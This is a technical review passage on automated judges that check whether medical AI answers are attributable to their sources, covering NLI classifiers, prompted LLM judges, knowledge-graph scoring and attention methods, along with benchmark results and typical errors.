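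A judge can check whether a claim and a quote are about the same subject only if the quote identifies its subject. For example, a guideline quote about aspirin that begins "should be counseled" omits which patients the advice is for. The judge could use the question to work out whom the claim was about, but not whether the guideline was about the same people. Similarly, the quote "reduced relapses by half" omits the drug if its name is in the previous sentence. A checker should therefore read enough of the source to identify the drug, the disease and the patients, even if the reader sees only the quote.

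A passage can also contain the drug and disease names from a claim without supporting the claim. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) gives an example from the label of diclofenac, which treats rheumatoid arthritis. One sentence reports that symptomatic liver disease is more common in patients with osteoarthritis than in those with rheumatoid arthritis, which does not support the claim that diclofenac treats rheumatoid arthritis. In another case, a search for hypertension in information about the drug histrelin found "idiopathic intracranial hypertension", which is raised pressure inside the skull, not high blood pressure.

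A passage can also concern the right drug and disease but the wrong stage of treatment. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the claim is about olaparib as maintenance treatment after a patient's first course of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The added passage reports a good result for olaparib, but in patients whose cancer had returned. A checker could read the result correctly and still apply it to the wrong patients. GPT-5.5 set aside the mismatched evidence in all five runs for this claim and for two others like it. The test was easier than writing an answer, because the model was given the claim and only had to judge the evidence.

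GPT-5.5 did worse when a claim's support depended on the number of independent studies. Researchers often publish several papers from one trial, and a model may treat them as separate confirmations. In an example from Krishna and colleagues about erenumab, a drug that prevents migraine, the model first read a report of a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of a different trial, ARISE. When asked directly, it identified ARISE as the independent trial every time. But when weighing the evidence for the claim, it counted the later STRIVE paper as independent confirmation in all five runs. The same happened with two other treatments.

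An explanation that counts two papers on the same trial as separate trials might state that "two independent trials" support a drug when there was only one. Each paper would support the finding, and only the number of trials would be wrong. In two further examples, Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the trial identifiers and told it to group papers by trial. It had double-counted in four runs in five, and with these changes it never did, while two smaller models continued to double-count in every run.

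## How automated judges assign the labels

Researchers use four main designs for automated judges. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier compares the claim with a passage. A prompted language model makes the same comparison. A graph matcher searches stored triples for the claim, and an attention method measures how strongly the generating model drew on each part of its input. Because these designs use different information, they miss different errors.

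### NLI classifiers

An NLI classifier is a fairly small language model trained on pairs of texts with human labels. To check c1 (that drugs blocking both kinds of beta receptor can narrow the airways in asthma), software joins P1 and c1 into one input. The classifier scores the three NLI labels and converts the scores into probabilities, for example 0.85 for entailment, 0.12 for neutral and 0.03 for contradiction. The judge then returns the most probable label, or accepts the claim only if the entailment probability exceeds a cutoff. With several passages, a common method is to check each one separately and keep the highest entailment probability, but this method cannot combine evidence from P1 and P2.

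A classifier's performance depends heavily on its training pairs. *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) reports F1 scores for several classifiers on SciFact, the set of scientific claims that AttrScore also used. DeBERTa, a general-purpose model trained on everyday pairs, scored 0.40. Further training on Romanov and Shivade's medical pairs raised its score to 0.74. The same training raised the score of PubMedBERT, a model built from biomedical papers, from 0.63 to 0.79.

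A classifier learns its standard of support from the people who labeled its training pairs, so a developer cannot tell it how strict to be. The clinicians who labeled Romanov and Shivade's pairs could use medical knowledge, so a classifier trained on those pairs probably leans toward the permissive standard. A classifier also gives no reason for its label, so a clinician who doubts the result has to reread the passage.

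### Prompted language models

A prompted judge receives definitions of the labels along with the claim and the passages. It writes a label, often with a quote and a short reason. It can account for conditions and exceptions and read several passages together.

The judge's prompt determines what counts as support. *MedRAGChecker* and *TripleCheck* both use a model to judge whether the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The prompt in *MedRAGChecker* forbids outside knowledge and requires at least one passage to support the claim explicitly. The prompt in *TripleCheck* lets the model also label a claim supported if it is "biologically plausible and consistent with accepted scientific background knowledge". Claim c5, that amlodipine is usually started at 5 mg daily, would be neutral under the strict prompt and probably supported under the lenient one. Two systems' support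 rates are therefore comparable only if the judges had similar instructions.

A judge that has only the text in its prompt cannot tell whether a reference exists. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* had three models rate how verifiable the citations were in 108 cases. The models rated whether the text looked well referenced rather than whether the references were real. In a second round, each judge received a report showing which PubMed identifiers existed, the titles of those papers and their relevance to the diseases in question.

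The choice of model affects the labels too. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two language models applied the same rubric to 100 outputs from systems that verify biomedical claims, a sample deliberately chosen to include many difficult cases. Agreement among the four raters was low on every part of the rubric, and one model's verdicts rarely matched either student's.

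### Citation checkers against expert labels

*BioACE* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) compared several kinds of checker against the same expert labels. The test data contains answers from 30 systems to 40 biomedical questions, with citations to PubMed abstracts. For each pair of answer sentence and abstract, experts had labeled the abstract as supporting, contradicting, neutral or not relevant. The main comparison merged the last three labels into "not attributable".

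The table shows how six checkers performed before any training on this kind of data. Precision is the share of a checker's accepted pairs that the experts also considered supporting. Recall is the share of the experts' supporting pairs that the checker accepted.

| Checker | Design | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Prompted language model | 76.7 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| AttrScore (Flan-T5 version) | Model trained to check attribution | 74.2 | 75.6 | 74.9 |
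| TRUE (T5 version) | NLI classifier | 77.6 | 57.3 | 65.9 |
| SummaC, zero-shot version | NLI on pairs of sentences | 70.1 | 59.7 | 64.5 |
| AlignScore | Model trained to score consistency | 75.2 | 53.8 | 62.7 |
| SummaC, trained version | NLI on pairs of sentences | 75.8 | 34.1 | 47.0 |

The checkers had similar precision but very different recall. The weaker ones mainly erred by rejecting sentences that the experts considered supported. In a hospital, that error would produce many false warnings.

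Even the best F1 is less impressive than it looks, because the data contained more attributable pairs than unattributable ones. A rule that accepted every citation would have an F1 above 66, and four of the six checkers scored lower than that. Training Llama 3.3 on labeled answers to other questions raised its F1 by only about one point, to 78.0. Giving it only the most similar sentence from the abstract, instead of the whole abstract, also made almost no difference (77.1).

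Gupta and colleagues also ranked the 30 systems by the share of their citations that supported the answer, once with automatic labels and once with the experts' labels. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order. It rose to 0.58 when the judge compared lists of atomic facts from the answer and the abstract. For rankings by the share of citations that contradicted the answer, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.40. A hospital using automatic labels to choose between two systems could therefore pick the worse one, even if the judge's F1 looks acceptable.

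### Teaching small judges to copy a large one

Prompting a large model to judge every claim is slow and expensive. *MedRAGChecker* reduces the cost through distillation, in which a large "teacher" model labels examples and smaller "student" models learn to reproduce the labels. *Med-V1*, another small judge, has three billion parameters and was trained on synthetic data.

The teacher in *MedRAGChecker* is GPT-4.1. It turns each answer into claims written as triples, such as "ibuprofen, may cause, GI bleeding", then labels each claim as entailed, neutral or contradicted by the retrieved passages. It also gives a probability for each label and a short quote as evidence. For neutral claims, it records whether the passages were relevant but insufficient, or irrelevant. This distinction is close to the one between extrapolated and unattributed claims, but the student models learn only the three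 main labels, so the final judge does not make it.

Three medical language models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, are trained on 80% of the labeled data. Another 10% is used for adjusting settings and the last 10% for testing. An ensemble combines the models' predictions, giving more weight on each label to the models with a higher F1 for it, so a model that is good at finding contradictions has more influence on the contradiction label. The ensemble costs about $0.0004 and takes 0.3 seconds per claim, compared with $0.02 and 2.1 seconds for GPT-4.1.

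| Checker | Accuracy (%) | F1, entailed | F1, neutral | F1, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 83.7 | 40.1 | 94.9 | 42.4 |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 85.6 | 50.3 | 94.5 | 27.3 |
| Meditron3-8B | 81.2 | 46.3 | 92.9 | 23.4 |
| Ensemble | 87.4 | 52.8 | 95.0 | 41.3 |

The ensemble's accuracy of 87.4% is misleading. Together with the F1 scores, it implies that about three-quarters or more of the test claims were neutral, so always answering "neutral" would also have been fairly accurate. The ensemble was much weaker on contradictions, which matter most for safety.

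Accuracy here also means agreement with GPT-4.1, not with clinicians. To test how much the choice of teacher mattered, the researchers had GPT-4o label the same claims. The two models agreed on 96.2% of labels for PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, but on only 32.1% (kappa 0.13) for MedRedQA, a set of questions the public posted on Reddit. A student trained on GPT-4o's labels would presumably judge answers to Reddit questions quite differently.

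An extra round of training that rewarded the students for matching the teacher's label did not reliably help. Afterward, Med-Qwen2 labeled 76.0% of the claims in its test as contradicted, up from 20.7%. The researchers left this step out of the main system.

### Combining text with a knowledge graph

A text check can accept a dangerous claim if the retrieved passages seem to support it. *MedRAGChecker* therefore also scores how plausible the claim is according to a knowledge graph. One version uses DRKG, a graph that researchers built to find new uses for existing drugs.

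Software first links the claim's subject and object to entries in the graph. It then scores the triple with TransE, a method that represents each entity as a point and each relation as a movement. If propranolol treats hypertension, starting at the point for propranolol and making the movement for "treats" should lead close to the point for hypertension. Let d be the remaining distance. The embedding score is

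e = σ(−d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and the e inside σ is the usual mathematical constant.

A distance cannot be negative, so this score is highest, at 0.5, for a perfect fit (d = 0). A distance of 2 scores 0.12. The full graph score is a weighted average of the embedding score and a measure of how well the names in the claim match those in the graph. Only the name match can raise the full score above 0.5, and a good name match shows that the software found the right entries, not that the claim is true.

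The next step combines the graph score s with the text score p, the probability of entailment from the student ensemble:

P = σ(β · logit(p) + (1 − β) · logit(s)), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The logit converts a probability to log odds, and β sets the weight of the text score. Suppose the text score is 0.9, the graph score is 0.2 and the weights are equal. The logits are 2.20 and −1.39, and their average is 0.41. Converting back gives 0.60, so the low graph score has reduced strong support to weak support.

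The embedding score cannot exceed 0.5, which has a logit of 0. If the graph score came from the embedding alone, even a perfect fit would therefore reduce a text score of 0.9 to 0.75 under this formula. An appendix describes an optional correction that stretches the graph scores so that the lowest in a development set becomes almost 0 and the highest almost 1. This removes the ceiling, but a score near 1 then means only that the claim was among the most plausible in that set.

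*MedRAGChecker* also has a more cautious rule, which uses the graph only when the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3, and otherwise keeps the text score. The example above still scores 0.60. However, the result jumps when the graph score crosses 0.3. With a text score of 0.9 and equal weights, a graph score of 0.29 reduces the result to 0.66, while a graph score of 0.31 leaves it at 0.90.

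Most scores from DRKG fall below 0.3, so the rule would apply in almost every case. The researchers therefore used it only with BioPortal, a collection of linked medical vocabularies. In BioPortal, the type of connection determines the score. For example, a direct relation such as an indication scores 0.9, while two terms that share a broader category score 0.2 to 0.7.

The graph score measures plausibility rather than attribution, whichever graph it comes from, because the graph is not part of what the system retrieved. The paper's example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. Aspirin in such children is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. The text score is 0.93, the graph score is 0.05 and the combined score is 0.18, so the checker rejects the claim. The rejection is a useful warning, but if a retrieved passage did recommend aspirin for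 these children, the claim would be attributable and false, and the combined label would not show that the source was bad.

Applying the formula to every claim can also cause the opposite error. With equal weights, a text score of 0.4 and a graph score of 0.9 combine to 0.71, so a claim could count as supported even though the passages barely address it. Reporting the two scores separately avoids both problems.

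### Whether the graph helped

The researchers compared the text-only judge with versions that used each graph. For answers written by Meditron3, DRKG raised the share of claims labeled contradicted from 14.6% to 27.3%, while BioPortal with the cautious rule lowered it to 13.5%. *MedRAGChecker* attributes the difference mainly to coverage, since DRKG covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims and BioPortal covered 94.2%. The evidence for this is mixed, because DRKG lowered the rate for Med-Qwen2's answers from 20.7% to 10.4%. The two graphs also use different scoring methods, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of coverage.

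The cautious rule can lower a claim's support but never raise it, yet the share of claims labeled entailed rose for all three answering models, by 1.8 to 7.3 percentage points, compared with the text-only judge. The increase must come from another step, perhaps from how the software converts combined scores back into labels. Both judges labeled the same answers, so the higher share does not show that the judge improved.

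Human labels are better evidence. Annotators labeled claims using only the retrieved passages. The judge with BioPortal matched them 69.8% of the time and the text-only judge 63.4%. The paper presents these as results for claims on which the two judges disagreed, but at most one judge can match the human label on each such claim, so the two rates could not add up to more than 100%. The figures probably include other claims too.

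A breakdown by subject suggests that a graph is useful for claims about drug side effects and disease treatment. When the graph changed a claim's label, the change was correct in 72% of cases for side effects and 68% for treatment. It did harm in 23% of claims about lifestyle, where the software found misleading connections between broad categories. Linking was also a problem for DRKG. In a sample of 100 claims, annotators found that the software had identified the subject correctly in 78% and the object in 76%.

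### Matching triples

González and colleagues at the drug company Novo Nordisk keep evidence from the retrieved passages separate from evidence in a graph. *TripleCheck* converts the answer and the passages into triples. If a triple from the answer also appears in the passages, they support that claim directly. If not, a language model decides whether the passages support the claim, using the lenient prompt described earlier. The system also checks the claim against the company's own knowledge graph, which draws on papers, clinical trials and patents.

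Each claim is then labeled as supported by both the passages and the graph, by the passages only, by the graph only, or by neither. Separate flags mark contradictions. The graph-only group helps identify claims that are probably true but lack a retrieved source. About 10% of the claims that SciFact treats as unsupported or contradicted fell into this group. One was that vitamin B12 deficiency raises blood levels of the amino acid homocysteine. This is well established, but the abstract supplied with the claim did not support it.

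On SciFact, *TripleCheck* had an F1 of 0.70, slightly lower than the two classifiers with medical training. The only user feedback came from one biomedical researcher, who reviewed 30 examples. The researcher liked the breakdown into small claims and often trusted the graph more than the passages. That trust may be misplaced, because software extracted the graph's relations.

Converting a sentence to triples can also change its meaning. The extraction prompt in *TripleCheck* limits names to a few words and relations to a fixed list. When the direction of a relation is unclear, the model must choose "Directed Link", a category that includes mere associations. In one published example, a sentence of the form "X represses Y in response to Z" became "X inhibits Y" and "Z induces X". The first triple omits the condition, and the second is not quite what the sentence stated.

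Linking names to standard terms can cause similar errors. If the software linked the drugs in P1 and c3 to the same general entry for beta blockers, the two triples could match, and c3's overstatement would pass as fully supported.

In *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph*, Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed (2026) apply a simpler rule in a pilot study from August 2026. They built a graph of 257 statements about cardiovascular care and generated 80 patient scenarios from it. For each scenario, a query retrieves the relevant part of the graph. Under this rule, a claim in the model's answer is unsupported if no triple in that part has the same subject, relation and object.

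In the worked example, a model recommends lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, for a 62-year-old with hypertension. The model makes four claims about how the drug works, including that it also lowers LDL cholesterol. The retrieved part of the graph has no triple for that claim, so the unsupported claim rate is 1/4.

Unlike the graph score in *MedRAGChecker*, this rule measures attribution to what the system retrieved. But it labels false claims, true claims that the small graph omits, and claims that conflict with the graph all as unsupported. The graph stores the population and the strength of the evidence for each statement, but the rule compares only the subject, relation and object, so a claim about the wrong group of patients could pass.

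Mumtaz and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with different extracts from the graph. The unsupported claim rate was 25.9% when the prompt contained general facts such as indications and side effects, 19.2% with causal pathways, and 11.4% with both. The model may have stayed closer to the evidence when it had more of it. Part of the decrease may come from the scoring, since a correct claim about a mechanism can match only if the retrieved extract includes that mechanism. The scoring was fully automatic, and the pilot did not compare it with human labels.

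### Signals from the generating model's attention

*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the attention weights that a language model computes as it writes, whereas the other designs judge the finished text. Attention weights determine how much each earlier word, or part of a word, contributes to the next one.

Their method, ClinTrace, works in three steps:

1. It splits the source document into sentences.
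2. For each word the model writes, it averages the attention weights across the whole network and adds up the weight on each source sentence. The sentence with the highest total becomes the word's likely source, and the total becomes the word's groundedness score.
3. For each sentence the model writes, it cites the source sentences that enough of the words point to, and it combines the words' scores into one groundedness score. A low score means that no source sentence received much attention.

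Yan and colleagues tested the method on summaries of radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations, so the sources were documents about individual patients, not retrieved medical literature. They used two models, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has extra medical training.

ClinTrace was good at finding the source of a sentence. On text-only documents, its F1 ranged from 88 to 97, compared with 29 to 42 when the model was asked to cite its own sources. ClinTrace was worse at detecting unsupported sentences. This was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance. Partly supported sentences counted as unsupported.

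| Method | Qwen3-8B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ClinTrace groundedness score | 0.586 | 0.767 |
| Similarity to the closest source sentence | 0.697 | 0.764 |

Simply comparing sentence meanings therefore worked about as well as ClinTrace for the medical model and clearly better for the general one. The test slightly favored ClinTrace, because the researchers tried six ways of combining its word scores and reported the best one for each model. They suggest that medical training makes attention more informative, but two models are too few to establish that.

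The score can still help decide which sentences a clinician should review. When the researchers withheld the lowest-scoring 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences, the share of fully supported sentences rose from 61.7% to 72.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied both the reference sources and the support labels, so these results partly measure agreement with another automated judge. The researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand.

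In one example, the source was a conversation about a patient with weight gain, infertility and a skin condition. The summary's first sentence repeated the weight gain and infertility and scored 0.027. Its last sentence scored 0.016. That sentence added that the skin condition is often linked to polycystic ovary syndrome, which nobody in the conversation had mentioned. The claim could be medically reasonable, but it was unattributed, and the lower score gave a reason to review it.

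However, attention cannot separate the four labels. A sentence that reverses a finding may draw on the source as strongly as one that repeats it, so a contradicted claim can get a high score. In two of the published examples, the heading "IMPRESSION:" had one of the highest scores. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that high attention does not prove that the source caused the model to write the sentence. The method needs the model's internal weights, which companies that offer models only through an online service generally do not provide.

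## Where automated checks misjudge paraphrase and inference

An automated judge can raise a false alarm by rejecting a claim that the passages support, or it can miss an unsupported claim by accepting it. False alarms waste clinicians' time and lead them to ignore the labels, while a miss can leave a wrong dose labeled as checked. Both errors often happen because the judge relies too much on shared wording, which makes it reject correct paraphrases and accept wrong claims that copy most of the passage.

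An automated judge and a person sometimes disagree because they apply different standards of support and nobody has written down which one applies, so a disagreement is not always an error.

### Same meaning, different words

The pairs in this table are illustrations, not quotations from guidelines. Every claim is attributable even under the strict standard, so a judge that rejects one raises a false alarm.

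| Difference | Passage | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Adrenaline is the first treatment for anaphylaxis. | Epinephrine is the first treatment for anaphylaxis. |
| Lay wording | Statins can cause myalgia. | Statins can cause muscle pain. |
| Abbreviation | ACE inhibitors reduce deaths in HFrEF. | ACE inhibitors reduce deaths in heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. |
| Converted unit | Start levothyroxine at 0.05 mg daily. | Start levothyroxine at 50 micrograms daily. |
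| Valid inference | Metformin is contraindicated if the eGFR is below 30. | A person with an eGFR of 25 should not take metformin. |

The first three pairs require only vocabulary, and the fourth adds simple arithmetic. In the last pair, eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, and the reader has to notice that 25 is below 30. Abbreviations are a particular risk because the same letters can have several meanings. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, so a judge that expands it wrongly can accept an unsupported claim or reject a supported one.

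### Same words, different meaning

In the next table, none of the claims is attributable, so a judge that accepts one has missed a problem.

| Change | Passage | Claim | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Do not give antibiotics routinely for acute bronchitis. | Give antibiotics routinely for acute bronchitis. | Contradicted |
| Dose | Start methotrexate at 7.5 mg once a week. | Start methotrexate at 7.5 mg once a day. | Contradicted |
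| Population | Dexamethasone reduces deaths among COVID-19 patients who need oxygen. | Dexamethasone reduces deaths among COVID-19 patients. | Extrapolated |
| Comparison | Apixaban caused less major bleeding than warfarin. | Warfarin caused less major bleeding than apixaban. | Contradicted |
| Gap filled from memory | P2, the list of first-line drugs for hypertension | c5: Amlodipine is usually started at 5 mg daily. | Unattributed |

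The methotrexate claim differs from its passage by one word, but taking the drug daily instead of weekly can be fatal. The apixaban claim has the same words as its passage in a different order, so a judge that ignored word order would score it as a perfect match.

The last miss comes from the judge's background knowledge, not from similar wording. The judge accepts the claim because it matches the usual dose of amlodipine, although P2 contains no doses. The dose is right, but the label still implies that a retrieved passage contains it. By relying on background knowledge, the judge would also accept a wrong dose whenever that knowledge was wrong.

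### A test of both directions on trial reports

*SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a competition in which each system read part of a breast cancer trial report and a short statement about it, then labeled the statement as entailed or contradicted. The organizers edited 500 test statements in ways that either kept the meaning or changed it. For example, replacing "14 days" with "2 weeks" as the length of a treatment protocol kept the meaning, while replacing it with "3 hours" changed it. ChatGPT wrote most of the edits, and people corrected them.

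The competition used two measures besides accuracy. Let f be 1 when a system answers "entailed" and 0 when it answers "contradicted". For an original statement y and an edited version x:

- **Consistency** is the average of 1 − |f(y) − f(x)| over edits that keep the correct label. It measures how often the answer stays the same when it should.
- **Faithfulness** is the average of |f(y) − f(x)| over edits that reverse the correct label, counting only originals that the system labeled correctly. It measures how often the answer changes when it should, which is yet another sense of the word.

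Either measure alone is easy to satisfy. A system that always answered "entailed" would have perfect consistency and zero faithfulness.

The 25 systems with published descriptions averaged 0.67 on consistency and 0.72 on faithfulness. On average, a system changed its answer for about a third of the edits that should have made no difference, and kept it for more than a quarter of the edits that should have changed it. F1 scores on the unedited statements did not reveal some of these failures. Two systems had similar F1 scores, 0.66 and 0.69, but faithfulness scores of 0.03 and 0.90.

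The systems date from early 2024, so their scores are poor evidence about current models. Jullien and colleagues do not report results by type of edit, so we cannot tell from the competition whether edits involving synonyms are harder than edits involving units. Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024) give a hint in the error analysis in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, where they found that their model tended to take shortcuts, especially when an edit preserved the meaning.

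Some of the inconsistency may come from the scoring. For 1,500 of the 3,224 meaning-preserving edits in the test set, the organizers added a definition from a medical thesaurus to the statement. Jullien and colleagues acknowledge that the trial report cannot confirm these definitions, but they treat them as true. A judge that required support for the whole text might accept the original statement and reject the longer one. The competition would count the rejection as an error, although it is correct under that strict standard.

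### Knowing a fact without applying it

A valid inference often depends on a fact that the passage leaves out, and a judge may have that fact and still not use it. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* measured this gap with 40 short clinical problems, ten for each of four kinds of reasoning. Six models labeled each problem ten times as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They also answered direct questions about the fact or principle behind each problem. The models were right on 92% of the direct questions but only 25% of the problems.

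In one problem, a 68-year-old woman with severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The claim is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, lower her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. When asked directly, models agreed that this dose is unsafe for her because it could cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. But in one answer to the problem itself, a model overlooked the danger and chose "neutral", partly because metformin is not known to protect the kidneys. Models averaged 4% accuracy on problems of this kind, which combine a drug, a dose and a patient.

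The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. The direct questions were easier because each one stated the danger and the model only had to agree or disagree. The answer key is also disputable. The paper defines a contradiction as two statements that cannot both be true, but an unsafe dose of metformin may still lower blood sugar, so "neutral" is defensible for at least part of the claim.

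In another problem, 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with silver sulfadiazine, with no comparison group, and the claim is that the drug speeds healing. The paper's discussion gives "neutral" as the correct answer, but its template for such problems gives "contradiction". If the scoring followed the template, models lost credit for answering "neutral".

Other answers were wrong by any standard. At least one labeled the wound-healing claim as entailed. In another problem, a woman has a mild fever, pain near one kidney and no cough, and the claim is that pneumonia is ruled out. A model accepted the claim because pneumonia seemed unlikely. A judge that made the same mistake with a guideline would treat "unlikely" as "excluded", and a clinician might skip a test that the patient needed.

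The most dangerous error in a support check would be a missed conflict, such as when an automated judge can identify propranolol as non-selective but still labels "Propranolol is safe for this man" unattributed.

### Overlooking part of the evidence

Clinical explanations often mention a possibility only to reject it, and a judge can mistake that possibility for the conclusion. For *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) had experts write out the reasoning steps for 500 difficult medical questions. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked whether explanations written by 12 other models included each step.

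In one case, the automated judge credited reasoning that the model had considered and later rejected. In another, it marked key information as missing when the experts had found it in the explanation. Measured against the experts' decisions, the judge's precision averaged 0.85 and its recall 0.84, so it wrongly gave credit about as often as it wrongly withheld it.

That judge was looking for expert steps in an explanation, but a judge checking whether a guideline supports a claim can make the same mistake. For example, a guideline passage might read, "Some clinicians prescribe drug A for this condition. Trials found no benefit, and we advise against it." A judge that relied on the first sentence could accept the claim that drug A is a reasonable choice.

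A judge can also rely on a summary of the evidence rather than the evidence itself. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with technical standards for the internet, where newer documents replace older ones much as they do in clinical guidelines. Four judges had to decide whether an answer cited a document that was still in force. They received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. In some runs they also received a line from a record of replacements, but the researchers had deleted half of its entries. Where an entry was missing, the record listed the old document as still in force.

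The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations with missing entries each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record, even though the judges still had both documents. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, restored few of the correct detections they had lost. The warning worked much better for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that newer ones had updated but not replaced, compared with none when the record had no warning.

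A hospital might give its judge a list of current guidelines for the same purpose. If the list omitted the 2025 edition of a guideline, the judge might accept advice from the 2015 edition even when given both editions. The size of the effect could be quite different in medicine. A hospital can measure it by deleting entries from its list and checking which outdated citations the judge still catches.

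### Judge errors and unstated standards

One way to sort disagreements is to label the claim under both the strict and the permissive standard. If the judge's label is wrong under both, the label is an error, but if it is right under one, the disagreement comes from an unstated standard.

By this test, a judge errs if it accepts any claim in the table of misses. A passage that gives a weekly dose does not support a claim of a daily dose under any standard. The permissive standard allows a textbook fact to connect a passage to a claim, but not to replace the passage, so accepting c5 is also an error. Rejecting a claim because it uses "epinephrine" where the passage uses "adrenaline" is an error too, since both standards assume the reader knows what the words mean.

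Calling claim c2, that propranolol is a poor choice for this man, extrapolated is right under the strict standard and wrong under the permissive one. Some unit conversions also depend on the standard. Converting 0.05 mg to 50 micrograms takes only arithmetic, but converting a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L to 126 mg/dL also requires the molecular weight of glucose. If a passage gives the diabetes threshold in mmol/L and the claim gives it in mg/dL, a strict judge could reasonably object, although most clinicians would find the objection useless.

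When Zhang and colleagues' two human readers disagreed with the judge, they always gave the claim more credit, so the disagreements look more like a difference in strictness than random error.

Sometimes the reference label is wrong or the question has no single answer. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 pairs of documents and statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, mostly outside medicine. Four models judged whether each document supported its statement. When a model disagreed with the human label, a language model screened the reasoning behind that judgment for completeness, coherence and soundness. This left 344 pairs for people to review. The reviewers found the original label wrong in 117 pairs, the model wrong in 68 and the remaining 159 ambiguous.

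The judge was clearly wrong in about a fifth of the reviewed disagreements. The share would probably be higher among all disagreements, because the screening removed those with poor reasoning. Across the full collection, at least 6.7% of the pairs had a wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. When the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous pairs, MiniCheck, a small specialized checker, fell from second place to fifth among nine models.

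For about a fifth of the ambiguous pairs, the right label depended on outside knowledge. In one example, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as names for the same football club, but a reader who didn't know the nickname might not. The right label for claim c2 also depends on outside knowledge.

Seo and colleagues also ran the models with two prompts. One asked whether the document strongly implied the statement. The other told the model to use only information in the document and to reject a statement if any of its information was missing from the document. The table shows how many of the 32 knowledge-dependent pairs each of three models accepted under each prompt.

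| Model | "Strongly implied" prompt | "Only the document" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 | 21 |
| o1 | 27 | 17 |
| o3-mini | 26 | 14 |

The second prompt also included nine worked examples, so its wording may not explain the whole change. But the models had the same knowledge under both prompts and differed only in how much of it they could use. A developer who had not decided how much they should use could mistake either set of answers for errors.

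Agreement scores can mislead too. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of a system that answers patients' questions after surgery. The hybrid version combined retrieval with fine-tuning (extra training on sample questions and answers). Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as the judge, scored 150 answers from each version for faithfulness and hallucination on five-point scales, using reference answers rather than retrieved passages. One clinician scored the same answers. The first two columns of figures give the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the clinician's.

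| Version | Correlation, faithfulness | Correlation, hallucination | Standard deviation of the clinician's faithfulness scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.901 | 0.901 | 1.64 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.882 | 0.725 | 1.10 |
| Retrieval | 0.821 | 0.802 | 0.94 |
| Hybrid | 0.734 | 0.813 | 0.69 |

The correlation between the judge's and the clinician's faithfulness scores fell from 0.901 for the baseline to 0.734 for the hybrid. Prabha and colleagues suggest that automated evaluation may be less reliable for more complex or nuanced answers. However, the clinician's scores also varied much less for the hybrid, because most of its answers got top marks, and a few small disagreements can then lower a rank correlation considerably. The hybrid's average scores were still close, at 4.6 from the judge and 4.7 from the clinician, and the correlations for hallucination did not fall in the same order.

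The drop is therefore weak evidence that the judge became less accurate. But it is a good reason to revalidate a judge when the system improves, because high agreement on a system with many obvious errors may not hold for one with a few subtle ones.

### Making the judge show its steps

Asking the judge to state the bridging premise helps most with disagreements about standards. For c2, the judge would write "Propranolol is a non-selective beta blocker" before giving its label. A strict reader could then call the claim extrapolated and a permissive reader could call it attributable, but each could see why the other disagreed. If the judge wrote "Bisoprolol is a non-selective beta blocker", a pharmacist could spot the mistake or software could look it up.

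The direct questions in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* suggest that models can usually verify a premise once it is stated. They do not show that a judge will think of the right premise unprompted, and inferences often fail at that step. A developer could reduce that risk by having the judge answer fixed questions about every drug claim, such as what class the drug belongs to and what its main contraindications are, before comparing the claim with the passages.

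In the stricter of Seo and colleagues' two prompts, the judge marks each of these steps as extracted from the document or inferred from it. On the corrected pairs, 11 of the 12 models did better with this prompt than with the other. GPT-4o's F1, for example, rose from 83.3 to 87.3. The worked examples may account for much of the improvement, and they are easy to add to any judge's prompt.

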